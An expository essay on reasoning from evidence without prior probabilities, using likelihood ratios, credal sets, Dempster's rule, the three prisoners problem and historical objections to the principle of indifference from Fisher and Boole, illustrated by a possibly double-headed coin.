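# Evidence without a prior probability, and the likelihood function that represents it

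## The problem, and three questions to keep apart

Much of statistics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief) deals with reasoning from an observation back to whatever produced it. The usual tool is Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century result that uses an observation to update the probability of a hypothesis. The theorem requires a probability for the hypothesis before the observation. An investigator may know exactly how probable each hypothesis makes the observation and still have no such prior probabilities. Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about what someone in that position can learn from the observation.

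In *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pucella pose the problem with a coin that is either fair or double-headed. Nobody says who picked it or how. Someone tosses it and it lands heads ten times in a row. (Their coin lands heads twenty times, or a hundred in another version, but ten heads raise the same difficulty.) How probable is it now that the coin is double-headed? Most people feel that ten heads count heavily for the double-headed coin, and much more than one head would. But if the coin came from a barrel holding a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin, it would almost certainly be fair even after ten heads. The problem doesn't say where the coin came from, yet the feeling that ten heads count for something does not seem to rest on any assumption about its origin.

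Starting probabilities can also be missing in realistic cases. Halpern and Pucella consider a program that monitors a computer system for intruders. Some behaviour is more probable from an intruder than from an ordinary user, but it is hard to say how probable it was at the outset that a particular user was an intruder. The philosopher Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, contrasts tuberculosis with general relativity. The incidence of tuberculosis in England, about 9.2 per 100,000, gives a starting probability that a randomly selected person has it, but no frequency gives a starting probability for general relativity. Tokhadze quotes Elliott Sober, who says we could have one if God had drawn the theory from an urn and we knew what else the urn contained.

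### The terms, and Bayes' theorem

An outcome is one of the things that could happen when someone makes an observation. Ten coin tosses have 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 1,024 possible outcomes, each a sequence of heads and tails. The observation, written O, is the outcome that did happen, here ten heads. The letters a and b stand for hypotheses, which for the coin are "the coin is double-headed" (a) and "the coin is fair" (b). Assume that exactly one of them is true.

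Both hypotheses are simple, meaning that each fixes a probability for every possible outcome. The fair-coin hypothesis gives each of the 1,024 sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The double-headed hypothesis gives ten heads a probability of 1 and every other sequence a probability of 0. "The coin is not fair" is a composite hypothesis, because it covers coins with every degree of bias and so fixes no single probability for ten heads.

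The prior probability P(a) is the probability of a before O is taken into account, and the posterior probability P(a|O), read "the probability of a given O", is its probability afterwards. The likelihood P(O|a) is the probability that hypothesis a gives to the observation O. For the coin, P(O|a) = 1 and P(O|b) = 1/1,024. If O stays fixed while the hypothesis varies, the likelihoods make up the likelihood function, L(a) = P(O|a). With two hypotheses the function has two values, and only their ratio, 1,024 to 1, matters.

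In everyday English "likelihood" and "probability" are synonyms, and this causes a lot of confusion. If a coin is fair, the probability of ten heads in ten tosses is about 0.001, but that is not the probability that the coin is fair given that result.

Bayes' theorem connects the two. In its ordinary form it is

P(a|O) = P(O|a) × P(a) / P(O),

where P(O), the overall probability of the observation, is P(O|a) × P(a) + P(O|b) × P(b) when a and b are the only possibilities. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, write this out for a single toss of such a coin and check which terms they have. They have P(O|a). They lack P(a), and they cannot work out P(O) without it.

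The theorem has a second form that separates what the observation contributes from what was there already. The odds of a against b are P(a) divided by P(b). Write the theorem once for a and once for b, divide one line by the other, and P(O) cancels:

P(a|O) / P(b|O) = [P(a) / P(b)] × [P(O|a) / P(O|b)].

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is 1,024 for the coin. If the coin came from the barrel, the prior odds on its being double-headed were one to a billion, and ten heads raise them to about one to 977,000. If someone chose between a double-headed coin and an ordinary one by tossing another, ordinary coin, the prior odds were even and the posterior odds are 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 0.999. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, but without an account of how the coin was chosen, there are no prior odds to multiply by it and so no posterior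 odds.

### Why a likelihood needs no prior

There is an obvious worry about this set-up. Textbooks usually define a conditional probability as a ratio, so that

P(O|a) = P(O and a) / P(a).

The likelihood has the prior P(a) in its denominator. If P(a) does not exist, the likelihood also appears to be undefined, and someone without a prior would have nothing to work with.

However, nobody finds the likelihood of a fair coin that way. To call a coin fair is to say that each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, whatever the other tosses do, so it follows from the meaning of the hypothesis that any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1,024. The same goes for any chance hypothesis, meaning any hypothesis about how probable various outcomes are. Tokhadze's example is the hypothesis that 25% of philosophy undergraduates are introverts. On that hypothesis, a philosophy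 undergraduate picked at random has a probability of 0.25 of being an introvert, and two people can agree on this even if they completely disagree about whether the hypothesis is any good. The philosopher James Hawthorne calls this feature the publicness of likelihoods.

Calculating the likelihood as a ratio gives the same number, because the prior cancels out. If the fair-coin hypothesis has any prior p greater than zero, the probability that the coin is fair and lands heads ten times is p × 1/1,024, and dividing by p gives 1/1,024. Tokhadze adds that P(O and a) and P(a) together determine P(O|a), but P(O|a) determines neither of them, so a person can know the likelihood without knowing either.

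This is enough when a prior exists but is unknown. It is less clearly enough when no prior exists. The philosopher Alan Hájek takes up that harder case in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), where he argues that the ratio formula fails as an account of conditional probability. Suppose you believe a coin is fair. The probability that it lands heads, given that Hájek tosses it fairly, is 1/2. But he has told you nothing about how likely he is to toss it fairly, and he thinks it quite rational for you to have no probability for that. The ratio formula would then make the answer 1/2 a ratio of two undefined quantities.

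Hájek considers three replies. You could assign the toss a probability of 1/2 because you have no reason to lean either way, but the same reasoning gives 1/2 to his tossing the coin while whistling "Waltzing Matilda", and soon the assignments conflict. You could hold that the ratio is known although its terms are not, as when two children balance on a seesaw and you can tell that they weigh the same without knowing what they weigh. But the children do have weights, whereas the toss has been assigned no probability. Or you could point out that every way of filling in the missing probability gives a ratio of 1/2, which is the cancelling argument again. Hájek accepts the arithmetic but answers that this is no longer the ratio formula, since it uses a whole collection of probability assignments where the formula uses one.

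Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion. The ratio formula remains as a constraint that holds whenever both terms exist and the denominator is above zero. Bayes' theorem requires only this constraint, so if a prior becomes available later, it can be multiplied by the likelihood. In one of his examples, quantum mechanics gives the probability that a particle shows "spin up" if a physicist measures it, but no probability that the physicist will decide to measure it.

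Easwaran disagrees in *Conditional Probabilities*. He would treat a mere gap either as a maximally imprecise probability, in which case the cancelling argument is enough, or as a proposition outside the range of the probability function. He also offers another way to have a likelihood without a prior, based on the frequentist view that a probability is the proportion of cases in which a result would occur over a long run of repetitions. A scientific hypothesis is true or false and is not the result of a repeatable experiment, so frequentists give it no probability, and Easwaran argues that one cannot condition on it either. On his view it is part of the background that fixes the probabilities of outcomes, and the better notation is P(O; a), with a semicolon.

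His urn example shows the difference. Suppose the hypothesis is that an urn holds 3 white and 7 black balls. If the first ball drawn is white and stays out, the chance that the second is black is 7/9. This is an ordinary conditional probability, which we can calculate with the ratio formula by dividing the chance of white then black, 7/30, by the chance of white first, 3/10. The calculation assumes the hypothesis about the urn but doesn't require a probability for it.

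The disagreement between Hájek and Easwaran matters a good deal for the theory of conditional probability, but it hardly affects the coin example, where the value is 1/1,024 on either view. A more practical limit is that only chance hypotheses yield likelihoods so directly. A theory that does not mention chances gives an observation a probability only when combined with a further assumption, such as one about the errors of the measuring instrument.

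### Belief, action and evidence

So the person watching the coin has likelihoods and no prior. Whether that is a serious handicap depends on what she wants to know. The statistician Richard Royall made this the starting point of his theory of evidence, and Royall (1997), in *Statistical evidence*, separates three questions that people tend to run together:

- What should I believe, now that I have this observation?
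- What should I do?
- How should I interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis against another?

His illustration is a diagnostic test that is positive for 95% of people who have a certain disease and for 2% of people who do not. A man tests positive. The likelihood of "he has the disease" is 0.95, the likelihood of "he does not" is 0.02, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. Rohde's lecture notes, *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence* (2004), go through three conclusions that a physician might draw and that sound incompatible: that the man probably does not have the disease, that he should have treatment for it, and that the result is evidence that he has it.

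What to believe about the man depends on the prior. Suppose one person in a thousand like him has the disease, so the prior is 0.001. Among 100,000 such people, 100 have the disease and 95 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 who do not have it, 1,998 also test positive. So 95 of the 2,093 positive results are correct, the posterior is about 0.045, and he probably does not have the disease. If instead one person in five like him has it, the prior odds are 1 to 4, the posterior odds are 47.5 to 4, and the posterior is about 0.92. Rohde finds that the dividing line is a prior of 0.0206, below which the man is more likely to be healthy than sick even after a positive result.

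The decision to treat depends on the posterior and on how bad the possible mistakes are. Rohde's rule is to choose the action with the smaller expected loss, which is the sum of its possible losses, each weighted by its posterior probability. Suppose the drug is mild and the illness dangerous, so that needlessly treating a healthy man causes 1 unit of harm, failing to treat a sick one causes 100, and the two correct actions cause none. With the prior of 0.001, the expected loss is about 0.95 for treating and about 4.5 for not treating, so the physician should treat the man even though he is probably healthy. If the treatment is so harsh that missing the disease is only 5 times as bad as treating needlessly, the expected loss of not treating falls to about 0.23, and the physician should not treat him.

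None of this changes whether the result is evidence of disease. A positive result is 47.5 times as probable if the man has the disease as if he does not, so under the law of likelihood (the rule that an observation supports whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable) it supports disease over health by that factor. Rohde says it is simply wrong to read a positive result as evidence that the man does *not* have the disease, whatever the prior or the costs.

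| Prior probability of disease | Harm of a missed case, relative to needless treatment | Posterior probability of disease | Probably healthy? | Treat? | Evidence of disease? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 times | 0.045 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 47.5 |
| 0.001 | 5 times | 0.045 | Yes | No | Yes, by 47.5 |
| 0.20 | 100 times | 0.92 | No | Yes | Yes, by 47.5 |

In the top row, all three of the physician's conclusions are right. Each of the other rows changes one circumstance, which makes one conclusion wrong but leaves the conclusion about the evidence unchanged.

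Many statisticians and philosophers of different persuasions have accepted this division, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo admits in *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a post on the blog Error Statistics that is hostile to Royall's theory. She herself grants only that the division sounds sensible at first. She mainly disputes Royall's answer to the question about evidence. She holds that an assessment of evidence must also consider how often the method that produced the evidence would mislead people, which the likelihood ratio alone omits. One can share her doubt and still keep the questions apart, because the medical case shows that belief and action depend on things that the test result does not contain.

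Anyone who knows the set-up can answer the question about evidence for the coin. Ten heads favour the double-headed coin over the fair one by 1,024 to 1. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays £1 if the coin is double-headed and costs £100 if it is fair. The bet is worth taking only if the posterior odds that the coin is double-headed are better than 100 to 1, which requires prior odds better than about 1 to 10. We can't work out from the ten tosses whether the prior odds were that high.

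## Why an observation alone fixes no posterior probability

Observing ten heads does not determine the posterior odds because it does not determine the prior odds. Even a very surprising observation does not, in general, narrow the range of possible posterior probabilities. Whatever posterior probabilities you choose, some prior leads to them and is easy to calculate, unless you give a positive probability to a hypothesis whose likelihood is zero.

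### The recipe and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses, exactly one of them is true, and each gives O a definite probability. Pick a target posterior, meaning a number q(a) for each hypothesis, with none of the numbers negative and all of them adding up to 1. The target must have q(a) = 0 for any hypothesis whose likelihood L(a) is zero, but is otherwise completely free. Now divide each of the other q(a) by L(a), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

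P(a) = [q(a) / L(a)] / C,

where C is the sum of all the terms q(a)/L(a). Give any hypothesis with zero likelihood a prior of 0.

Bayes' theorem turns this prior into the target. Multiplying P(a) by L(a) gives q(a)/C. These products, summed over all the hypotheses, equal P(O), and since the q(a) add up to 1, P(O) = 1/C. Dividing q(a)/C by P(O) gives the posterior q(a). This works because updating multiplies each prior by a likelihood, and dividing by that likelihood beforehand cancels the effect.

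In the other direction, a hypothesis with zero likelihood has a posterior of zero whatever its prior was, provided that P(O) is above zero. So the posteriors that O allows are exactly the probability distributions over the hypotheses with positive likelihood. O can strike hypotheses off the list, but it puts no other limit on the posterior. (If every hypothesis on the list has zero likelihood, there is no posterior at all, and the true hypothesis must be missing from the list.)

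The same method works with more than two hypotheses. Besides the fair and double-headed coins, there might be a coin c that lands heads three-quarters of the time and a coin d with tails on both sides. The likelihoods of ten heads are 1 for the double-headed coin, 0.00098 for the fair coin, 0.056 for c and 0 for d, so ten heads rule out d. Suppose someone wants to be 98% sure of c, with 1% left for each of the other two, even though ten heads are about 18 times as probable with the double-headed coin as with c. The recipe gives priors of 0.629 for c, 0.370 for the fair coin and 0.0004 for the double-headed one. These priors would be right for a coin drawn at random from a box of 10,000, of which 6,293 were like c, 3,703 were fair and 4 were double-headed.

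### Ten heads, and a hundred

If the coin must be either fair or double-headed, it is quicker to work with odds, because the prior odds needed to reach any target posterior odds are the target divided by 1,024. The last column of the table gives the probability that an eleventh toss lands heads, which is the average of 1 (if the coin is double-headed) and 1/2 (if it is fair), weighted by their posterior probabilities.

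| Posterior for "double-headed" after ten heads | Prior that leads to it | Roughly | Probability that the next toss lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00001 | 1 in 101,000 | 0.505 |
| 50% | 0.00098 | 1 in 1,025 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.088 | 1 in 11 | 0.995 |

We can easily imagine a situation that fits each row. Double-headed coins are rare enough in ordinary change that the probability in the first row might be too high, though one in 11 might be too low in a joke shop.

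The last column matters to someone who doesn't care which coin it is and only wants to predict the next toss. The prediction depends on the posterior, so without a prior the predicted probability of heads can be anything from 1/2 to 1. Halpern and Pucella describe a model in which the choice of coin has no probability. In that model, we can conclude only that the probability of heads on the next toss is either 1/2 or 1. This conclusion, which they call hardly useful, holds before the first toss and still holds after a hundred heads in a row.

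A longer run of heads doesn't remove the difficulty. Halpern and Pucella consider a hundred heads from a coin that is either fair or, with a prior probability of 10^-100, double-headed. The hundred heads multiply the odds of a double-headed coin by 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which brings them to about 1.3 × 10^-70. The coin is still almost certainly fair, and the run was extremely unlikely. Reaching even odds would take about 232 more heads.

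It seems right that nobody should assign a prior of 10^-100 to something as ordinary as a trick coin. Magicians own double-headed coins, and anyone who knows this should assign a much higher prior. But they knew it before the tosses and could not have learned it from them. This reason for rejecting certain priors therefore supports the claim that a posterior depends on something besides O.

The tosses determine how the posterior depends on the prior, so Halpern and Pucella treat evidence as a function that takes a prior and returns a posterior. Someone who has seen the ten heads knows this function but needs a prior to get a posterior from it.

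### Starting from every prior at once

Someone who can't justify any single prior can use a set of them together, called a credal set, and see what they have in common after the update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee, each member of which has a definite opinion about everything. To represent total ignorance, the committee would need a member for every possible opinion, and this set is called the vacuous prior. Martin (2022) argues in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* that having no prior information means having every prior, since someone who knows nothing about the hypotheses has no grounds for ruling any prior out.

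The usual way to update a credal set is the generalized Bayes rule. Each committee member applies Bayes' theorem to her own prior, and the resulting posteriors make up the new set. A common summary of a credal set is the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to a hypothesis. For the coin, the vacuous prior gives "double-headed" a range from 0 to 1.

After ten heads the range is still 0 to 1. This follows from the recipe, because every posterior comes from some prior and every prior is in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia article contains another short proof for two hypotheses. If x is the prior probability of a, its posterior probability is

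L(a)x / [L(b) + (L(a) − L(b))x].

This is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, and it changes continuously in between, so it takes every value from 0 to 1. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) prove more generally that if the probabilities a credal set gives to a statement range from 0 to 1, they still do after a generalized Bayes update, however informative the observation. Martin concludes that someone who starts from the vacuous prior and updates by this rule cannot learn from data.

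Removing the extreme committee members, who were certain from the start and whom no evidence could move, hardly helps, because the remaining posteriors still include every value strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the priors in the table above are all strictly between 0 and 1, and they lead to posteriors of 1%, 50% and 99%.

The result is puzzling because all the remaining members do learn. We can place their prior odds along a line, with even odds at zero, odds of 2 to 1 at the first mark to the right, 4 to 1 at the second, and 1 to 2 at the first mark to the left. Each head doubles the odds, so ten heads move every member ten marks to the right. But the line has no end in either direction, so it looks the same after all of it slides ten marks.

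Gong and Meng's theorem requires every prior in the set to give O a probability above zero. The two-coin example meets this condition, because even the prior that puts all its probability on the fair coin gives ten heads a probability of 1/1,024. If we add the double-tailed coin d, the set includes a prior that puts all its probability on d and so gives ten heads a probability of 0. Updating that prior by Bayes' theorem would mean dividing zero by zero. The standard convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia article also adopts, is to drop such priors and update the rest. The rest all give d a posterior of 0, so its range shrinks from 0–1 to 0, while the ranges for the fair and double-headed coins stay at 0–1. Starting from total ignorance, an observation can narrow the ranges only if some hypothesis gives it a likelihood of zero.

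Philosophers call the problem belief inertia, and they disagree about how bad it is. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard work on credal sets, was untroubled by it. He regarded the vacuous prior as a trivial model of a trivial state of mind and did not expect it to be much use in practice. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes from belief inertia that the vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that the problem is worse than people had noticed. A person who can suffer from belief inertia may end up with different beliefs depending on whether she got the evidence before or after becoming aware of new possibilities, which Xu finds hard to accept.

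Walley and Rinard would both advise a person who wants to learn to start from something narrower than the vacuous prior, such as a nearly vacuous set. That may be good advice, but it means ruling out some priors before the tosses, for reasons that have nothing to do with them.

Another proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia article is to use the observation to rule out priors. After seeing O, the person would drop every prior that made O extremely improbable and update the rest. According to the article, more work is needed to make this precise, but the coin shows roughly what would happen. If she drops every prior that gave ten heads a probability below 5%, the lowest remaining posterior for "double-headed" is about 0.98. With a cut-off of 1% it is about 0.90, and with 0.2% it is about 0.51. With a cut-off below 1/1,024, no prior drops out and the range is 0 to 1 again. So the answer depends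 heavily on a cut-off that someone has to choose. The prior that fits the barrel of a billion coins gives ten heads a probability of only about 0.001, so all three of the higher cut-offs rule it out. If the coin came from that barrel, she would have discarded the correct prior.

### Whether enough data would settle it

A more common reply is that none of this matters in the long run, because enough data will outweigh any prior. This reply has a theorem behind it, which Joseph Doob proved in 1949. As Martin explains, the posterior probabilities from a fixed prior converge on the truth as independent observations accumulate, except in a set of cases to which the prior itself gives a probability of zero. In the coin example, the only exceptions are priors of 0 for the true hypothesis. If the coin is double-headed, anyone who gave this a prior above 0 will become arbitrarily confident of it,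 given enough tosses. If the coin is fair, a tail will almost certainly turn up eventually and rule out a double-headed coin.

This is true, and it is a good reply for someone who has a prior. It doesn't help someone who has only the set of all priors, because the amount of data needed to swamp a prior depends on the prior. The table shows the posterior for "double-headed" after increasingly long runs of heads.

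| Heads in a row | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from one in a billion | Starting from 10^-100 | Prior that still leaves the posterior at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 10^-97 | 0.00098 |
| 40 | nearly 1 | 0.999 | 10^-88 | 9 × 10^-13 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 10^-70 | 8 × 10^-31 |
| 400 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 4 × 10^-121 |

Each of the three middle columns gets close to 1 far enough down the table. But every row also has a prior, shown in the last column, that gives a posterior of 1/2, and any smaller prior leaves the coin probably fair. Enough heads will convince anyone with a non-zero prior, but no single number of heads is enough for every non-zero prior. In mathematical terms, the convergence is not uniform. The committee as a whole never agrees, because after any number of heads some members have hardly changed their minds.

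The person can draw a conclusion about the posterior if she can set a lower bound on her prior probability that the coin is double-headed. If that bound is one in a billion, 37 heads in a row raise every prior she allows to a posterior of at least 99%. In most real cases people could defend a much higher bound. I think the swamping argument feels so convincing because we usually do know enough to set a bound, and we do it without noticing. But the tosses don't provide one, and neither does anything else in the problem as Halpern and Pucella pose it.

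### Updating rules that do learn from ignorance

Gong and Meng compare the generalized Bayes rule with two other ways to update a credal set. One of these, Dempster's rule, which the statistician Arthur Dempster introduced in the 1960s, can sharpen a vacuous prior. Under the generalized Bayes rule, each committee member divides her own probability for "a and O" by her own probability for O, and the upper probability of a is the largest result. Under Dempster's rule, you divide the largest probability that any member gives to "a and O" by the largest probability that any member gives to O. These two probabilities can come from different members. The lower probability of a is 1 minus the upper probability that a is false.

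Dempster's rule gives the narrow range that people want for the coin, but it combines two opinions that no single committee member holds. The largest probability that any member gives to "the coin is fair and lands heads ten times" is 1/1,024, and it comes from a member who is certain that the coin is fair. The largest probability that any member gives to ten heads is 1, and it comes from a member who is certain that the coin is double-headed. The rule divides the first number by the second, so the upper probability that the coin is fair is 1/1,024, and the lower probability that it is double-headed is about 0.999. But if the coin came from the barrel, the correct posterior for "double-headed" is about one in 977,000, far outside the range from 0.999 to 1. Any rule that narrows a vacuous prior can exclude the correct posterior in this way, because each posterior it leaves out is correct for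 some prior in the original set.

Gong and Meng's examples show that Dempster's rule can go wrong in a worse way. In one, which they take from the statistician Andrew Gelman, the world's greatest boxer is to fight the world's greatest wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that the coin landed heads if the boxer won and tails if he lost. Before the report, the boxer's chance of winning could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and Dempster's rule changes it to exactly 1/2. The opposite report would also have led to 1/2, so the rule seems to justify an answer of 1/2 before anyone hears the report. Gong and Meng think 1/2 is reasonable if the witness means that the coin somehow decided the fight. If he merely happened to see both events, they think it makes more sense to leave the boxer's chance anywhere from 0 to 1.

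Their main example against the rule is the three prisoners problem. Prisoners X, Y and Z are due for execution, but the authorities have picked one of them at random for parole instead. X asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names Y. The prior probability of parole is known to be 1/3 for each prisoner, but a likelihood is missing. If Z has the parole, the guard has to name Y. If X has it, the guard can name either Y or Z, and X has not been told how he would choose. If g is the probability that the guard would name Y in that case, X's posterior chance of parole is g/(1 + g), which is 0 if g is 0, 1/3 if g is 1/2 and 1/2 if g is 1.

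Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, which amounts to assuming that g is 1. If the guard had named Z, the rule would also have given 1/2, which amounts to assuming that he was certain to name Z if X had the parole. These assumptions contradict each other, because the guard names only one prisoner and the two probabilities must add up to 1. If X follows the rule, he knows in advance that his chance of parole will go up from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever prisoner the guard names.

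Someone could profit from X's beliefs by selling him two tickets. Before X talks to the guard, he thinks he has a 2/3 chance of dying, so he should be willing to pay £65 for a ticket that pays £100 if he dies. After the guard answers, he thinks he has an even chance of living, so he should be willing to pay £45 for a ticket that pays £100 if he lives. He has spent £110, and exactly one ticket will pay out, so he loses £10 whatever happens. Gong and Meng call this a sure loss, and it is a standard sign that a set of probabilities is incoherent.

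The other rule they consider, the Geometric rule, uses the smallest probabilities where Dempster's rule uses the largest. It does no better, because it lowers X's chance to 0 whichever name he hears.

| Rule | X's chance of parole, whichever name he hears | Can it sharpen a vacuous prior? | Can it lead to a sure loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 0 to 1/2 | No | No |
| Dempster's | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
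| Geometric | 0 | No | Yes |

Most writers on the problem accept the generalized Bayes answer, although it has an odd consequence. X starts with a precise chance of 1/3 and ends with a range from 0 to 1/2 whatever the guard says, so he seems to know less after asking. Gong and Meng point out that the range is also looser than it needs to be, because the two possible answers constrain each other. If X's chance is 1/2 when the guard names Y, it must be 0 when the guard names Z.

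None of the three rules both avoids sure losses and can learn from complete ignorance, though this seems a modest requirement. Dempster's rule gives a definite answer by making assumptions about the guard's habits, about which X knows nothing, and it makes different assumptions depending on which name the guard gives.

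## Whether ignorance can supply the missing prior

Almost any posterior is possible, depending on the prior, so a person who wants a posterior has to get a prior from somewhere. One old proposal is that if she has no frequencies and doesn't know how the coin was chosen, she can get the prior from her ignorance. On this view, since nothing she knows favours one hypothesis over another, she should treat them as equally probable.

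This rule is the principle of indifference. Tokhadze states it for a finite list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. If there are n hypotheses and the evidence favours none of them, each gets a prior of 1/n. For the coin, each hypothesis gets a prior of 1/2, and the posterior for "double-headed" after ten heads is about 0.999, as before.

### Dividing up the possibilities

The answer depends on how she writes the list. Suppose the mint puts fifty different designs on the tails side of its fair coins. "The coin is fair" then splits into fifty hypotheses, each of which gives ten heads a probability of 1/1,024, and "the coin is double-headed" becomes the fifty-first. If she gives each a prior of 1/51, the posterior odds that the coin is double-headed are 1,024 to 50, a probability of about 0.95. She knows no more than before about where the coin came from, and the designs make no difference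 to how it lands.

Fisher (1922) gives a general form of this objection. Suppose an observation could come from either of two conditions, and the principle puts their posterior probabilities in the ratio x to y. Splitting the first condition into two versions that produce the observation equally often changes the ratio to 2x to y. Fisher thought this should not change the conclusion, and he knew of no criterion for telling relevant distinctions from irrelevant ones.

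We could try to repair the principle by counting hypotheses as one if they give every outcome the same probability. This would make the fifty designs one hypothesis again, but it doesn't help when nobody knows all the hypotheses. Tokhadze gives the example of quantum gravity, where physicists have a few worked-out theories and nobody thinks these are the only possibilities. With three theories and a fourth hypothesis, "none of these", each gets a probability of 1/4. If someone then publishes another theory, each gets 1/5, so the first three become less probable although no experiment has tested them.

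### One success and three flat priors

The difficulty is worse when the hypotheses form a continuous range. Suppose a trial succeeds with an unknown probability t, from 0 to 1. Someone runs it once and it succeeds. How probable is it now that t is above 0.5?

The principle of indifference suggests a flat prior on t, which gives equal probabilities to ranges of equal length. After one success, the likelihood of each value of t is t itself, because t is the probability of a success. So the posterior density, the height of a curve whose area represents probability, rises in a straight line from t = 0 to t = 1. The region under the line is a triangle. The part to the left of 0.5 has half the base and half the height, so it has a quarter of the area. The posterior probability that t is above 0.5 is therefore 0.75.

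But she could have started with t², the probability of two successes in a row. If she knows nothing about t, she knows nothing about t² either, so the principle suggests a flat prior on u = t². The likelihood of u is √u, and the area under this curve up to any value of u is proportional to u^1.5. Since t = 0.5 corresponds to u = 0.25, the share of the area below that point is 0.25^1.5 = 0.125. The posterior probability that t is above 0.5 is now 0.875.

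The likelihood ratio is the same on both scales, because a change of scale renames each hypothesis without changing the probability it gives to a success. The hypothesis t = 0.8 makes a success twice as probable as t = 0.4 does. On the other scale, these hypotheses are u = 0.64 and u = 0.16. Their likelihoods are √0.64 = 0.8 and √0.16 = 0.4, so the ratio is still 2.

Fisher made the point with an angle instead of a square. His angle θ satisfies sin θ = 2t − 1, so it runs from −90° to 90° as t runs from 0 to 1, and he thought it a more suitable scale than t for some purposes. A flat prior on the angle gives a third answer, 1/2 + 1/π, or about 0.818. He also complained that the flat prior derives exact knowledge of t's distribution from complete ignorance. In *Inverse Probability* (1930), Fisher notes that the times a group of men take to run 100 yards have a different distribution from their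 speeds. Suppose all you know about a runner is that he takes between 10 and 20 seconds. If you spread your belief evenly over his time, the probability that he takes less than 15 seconds is 1/2. If you spread it evenly over his speed, between 5 and 10 yards per second, the probability is 2/3.

| Prior | P(t above 0.5) before the trial | P(t above 0.5) after one success | Prior probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 successes in two trials | Likelihood ratio of t = 0.8 to t = 0.4 |
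|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on t | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 |
| Flat on t² | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 2 |
| Flat on Fisher's angle | 0.5 | 0.818 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 2 |

### Bayes's argument and Boole's bag

Thomas Bayes gave a reason for preferring the first row in a note to the essay that contains his theorem. Someone who knows nothing about the trial has no reason to expect one number of successes more than another. In two trials, then, 0, 1 and 2 successes should each have a probability of 1/3, and the possible numbers of successes should also be equally probable in any larger number of trials. The flat prior on t has this property and the other two do not. The number of successes stays the same whatever scale we use for t. Aldrich (2008) reports in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem* that the statisticians A. W. F. Edwards and Stephen Stigler think this argument protects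 the flat prior on t from Fisher's objection.

Bayes's assumption that every number of successes is equally probable answers the objection about scales. But two trials also have four possible sequences of success and failure, and someone who knows nothing has no more reason to expect one sequence than another. If each sequence has a probability of 1/4, then exactly one success has a probability of 1/2, which contradicts the 1/3 that follows from Bayes's assumption.

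The logician George Boole had already shown how much depends on this choice in *The Laws of Thought* (1854). He began with the rule of succession, which follows from the flat prior on t and was usually illustrated with the sunrise. If a trial has succeeded m times in a row, the rule gives a probability of (m + 1)/(m + 2) that it will succeed again. For a coin that could have any degree of bias and has landed heads on all ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss would be 11/12.

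Boole then replaced the sunrise with a bag of infinitely many balls, some white and some black. The flat prior treats every proportion of white balls as equally probable, but Boole treated every possible colouring of the individual balls as equally probable. In a bag of two balls, the probability of one ball of each colour is 1/3 under the flat prior and 1/2 under Boole's assumption. In a bag of a thousand, more than 99% of the colourings are between 45% and 55% white. With infinitely many balls, drawing from the bag is like tossing a fair coin, so the probability that the next ball is white stays at 1/2 however many white balls have been drawn in a row. Under the flat prior, a run of white balls quickly raises that probability towards 1.

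Boole concluded that when people use a hypothesis to make up for missing data, the answer generally varies with the hypothesis, and that probability theory does not help them choose one. Fisher counted him, with John Venn and George Chrystal, among the critics whose objections had been decisive. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, went back to the writings of the period and found instead that inverse probability, the old name for this use of Bayes' theorem, stayed theoretically respectable until the 1920s, at least in a modified form. Fisher's own work and then Jerzy Neyman's eclipsed it for the next quarter of a century. Aldrich adds that it is unclear how many of the earlier critics Fisher had read when he first cited them.

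Boole's text fits Zabell's account better than Fisher's. Boole wrote that he was diffident about disagreeing with mathematicians generally on these points. Fisher admitted in 1922 that his first statement of the method of maximum likelihood had rested on inverse probability. Critics did ridicule the rule of succession, and Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, names Venn and the economist John Maynard Keynes among them.

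### Formal priors

Many statisticians still use formal priors, which come from a rule rather than anyone's opinion about the case. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, trace the practice to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used flat priors to express ignorance. Statisticians who develop the best modern versions accept Fisher's complaint and look for a rule that gives the same answer on every scale.

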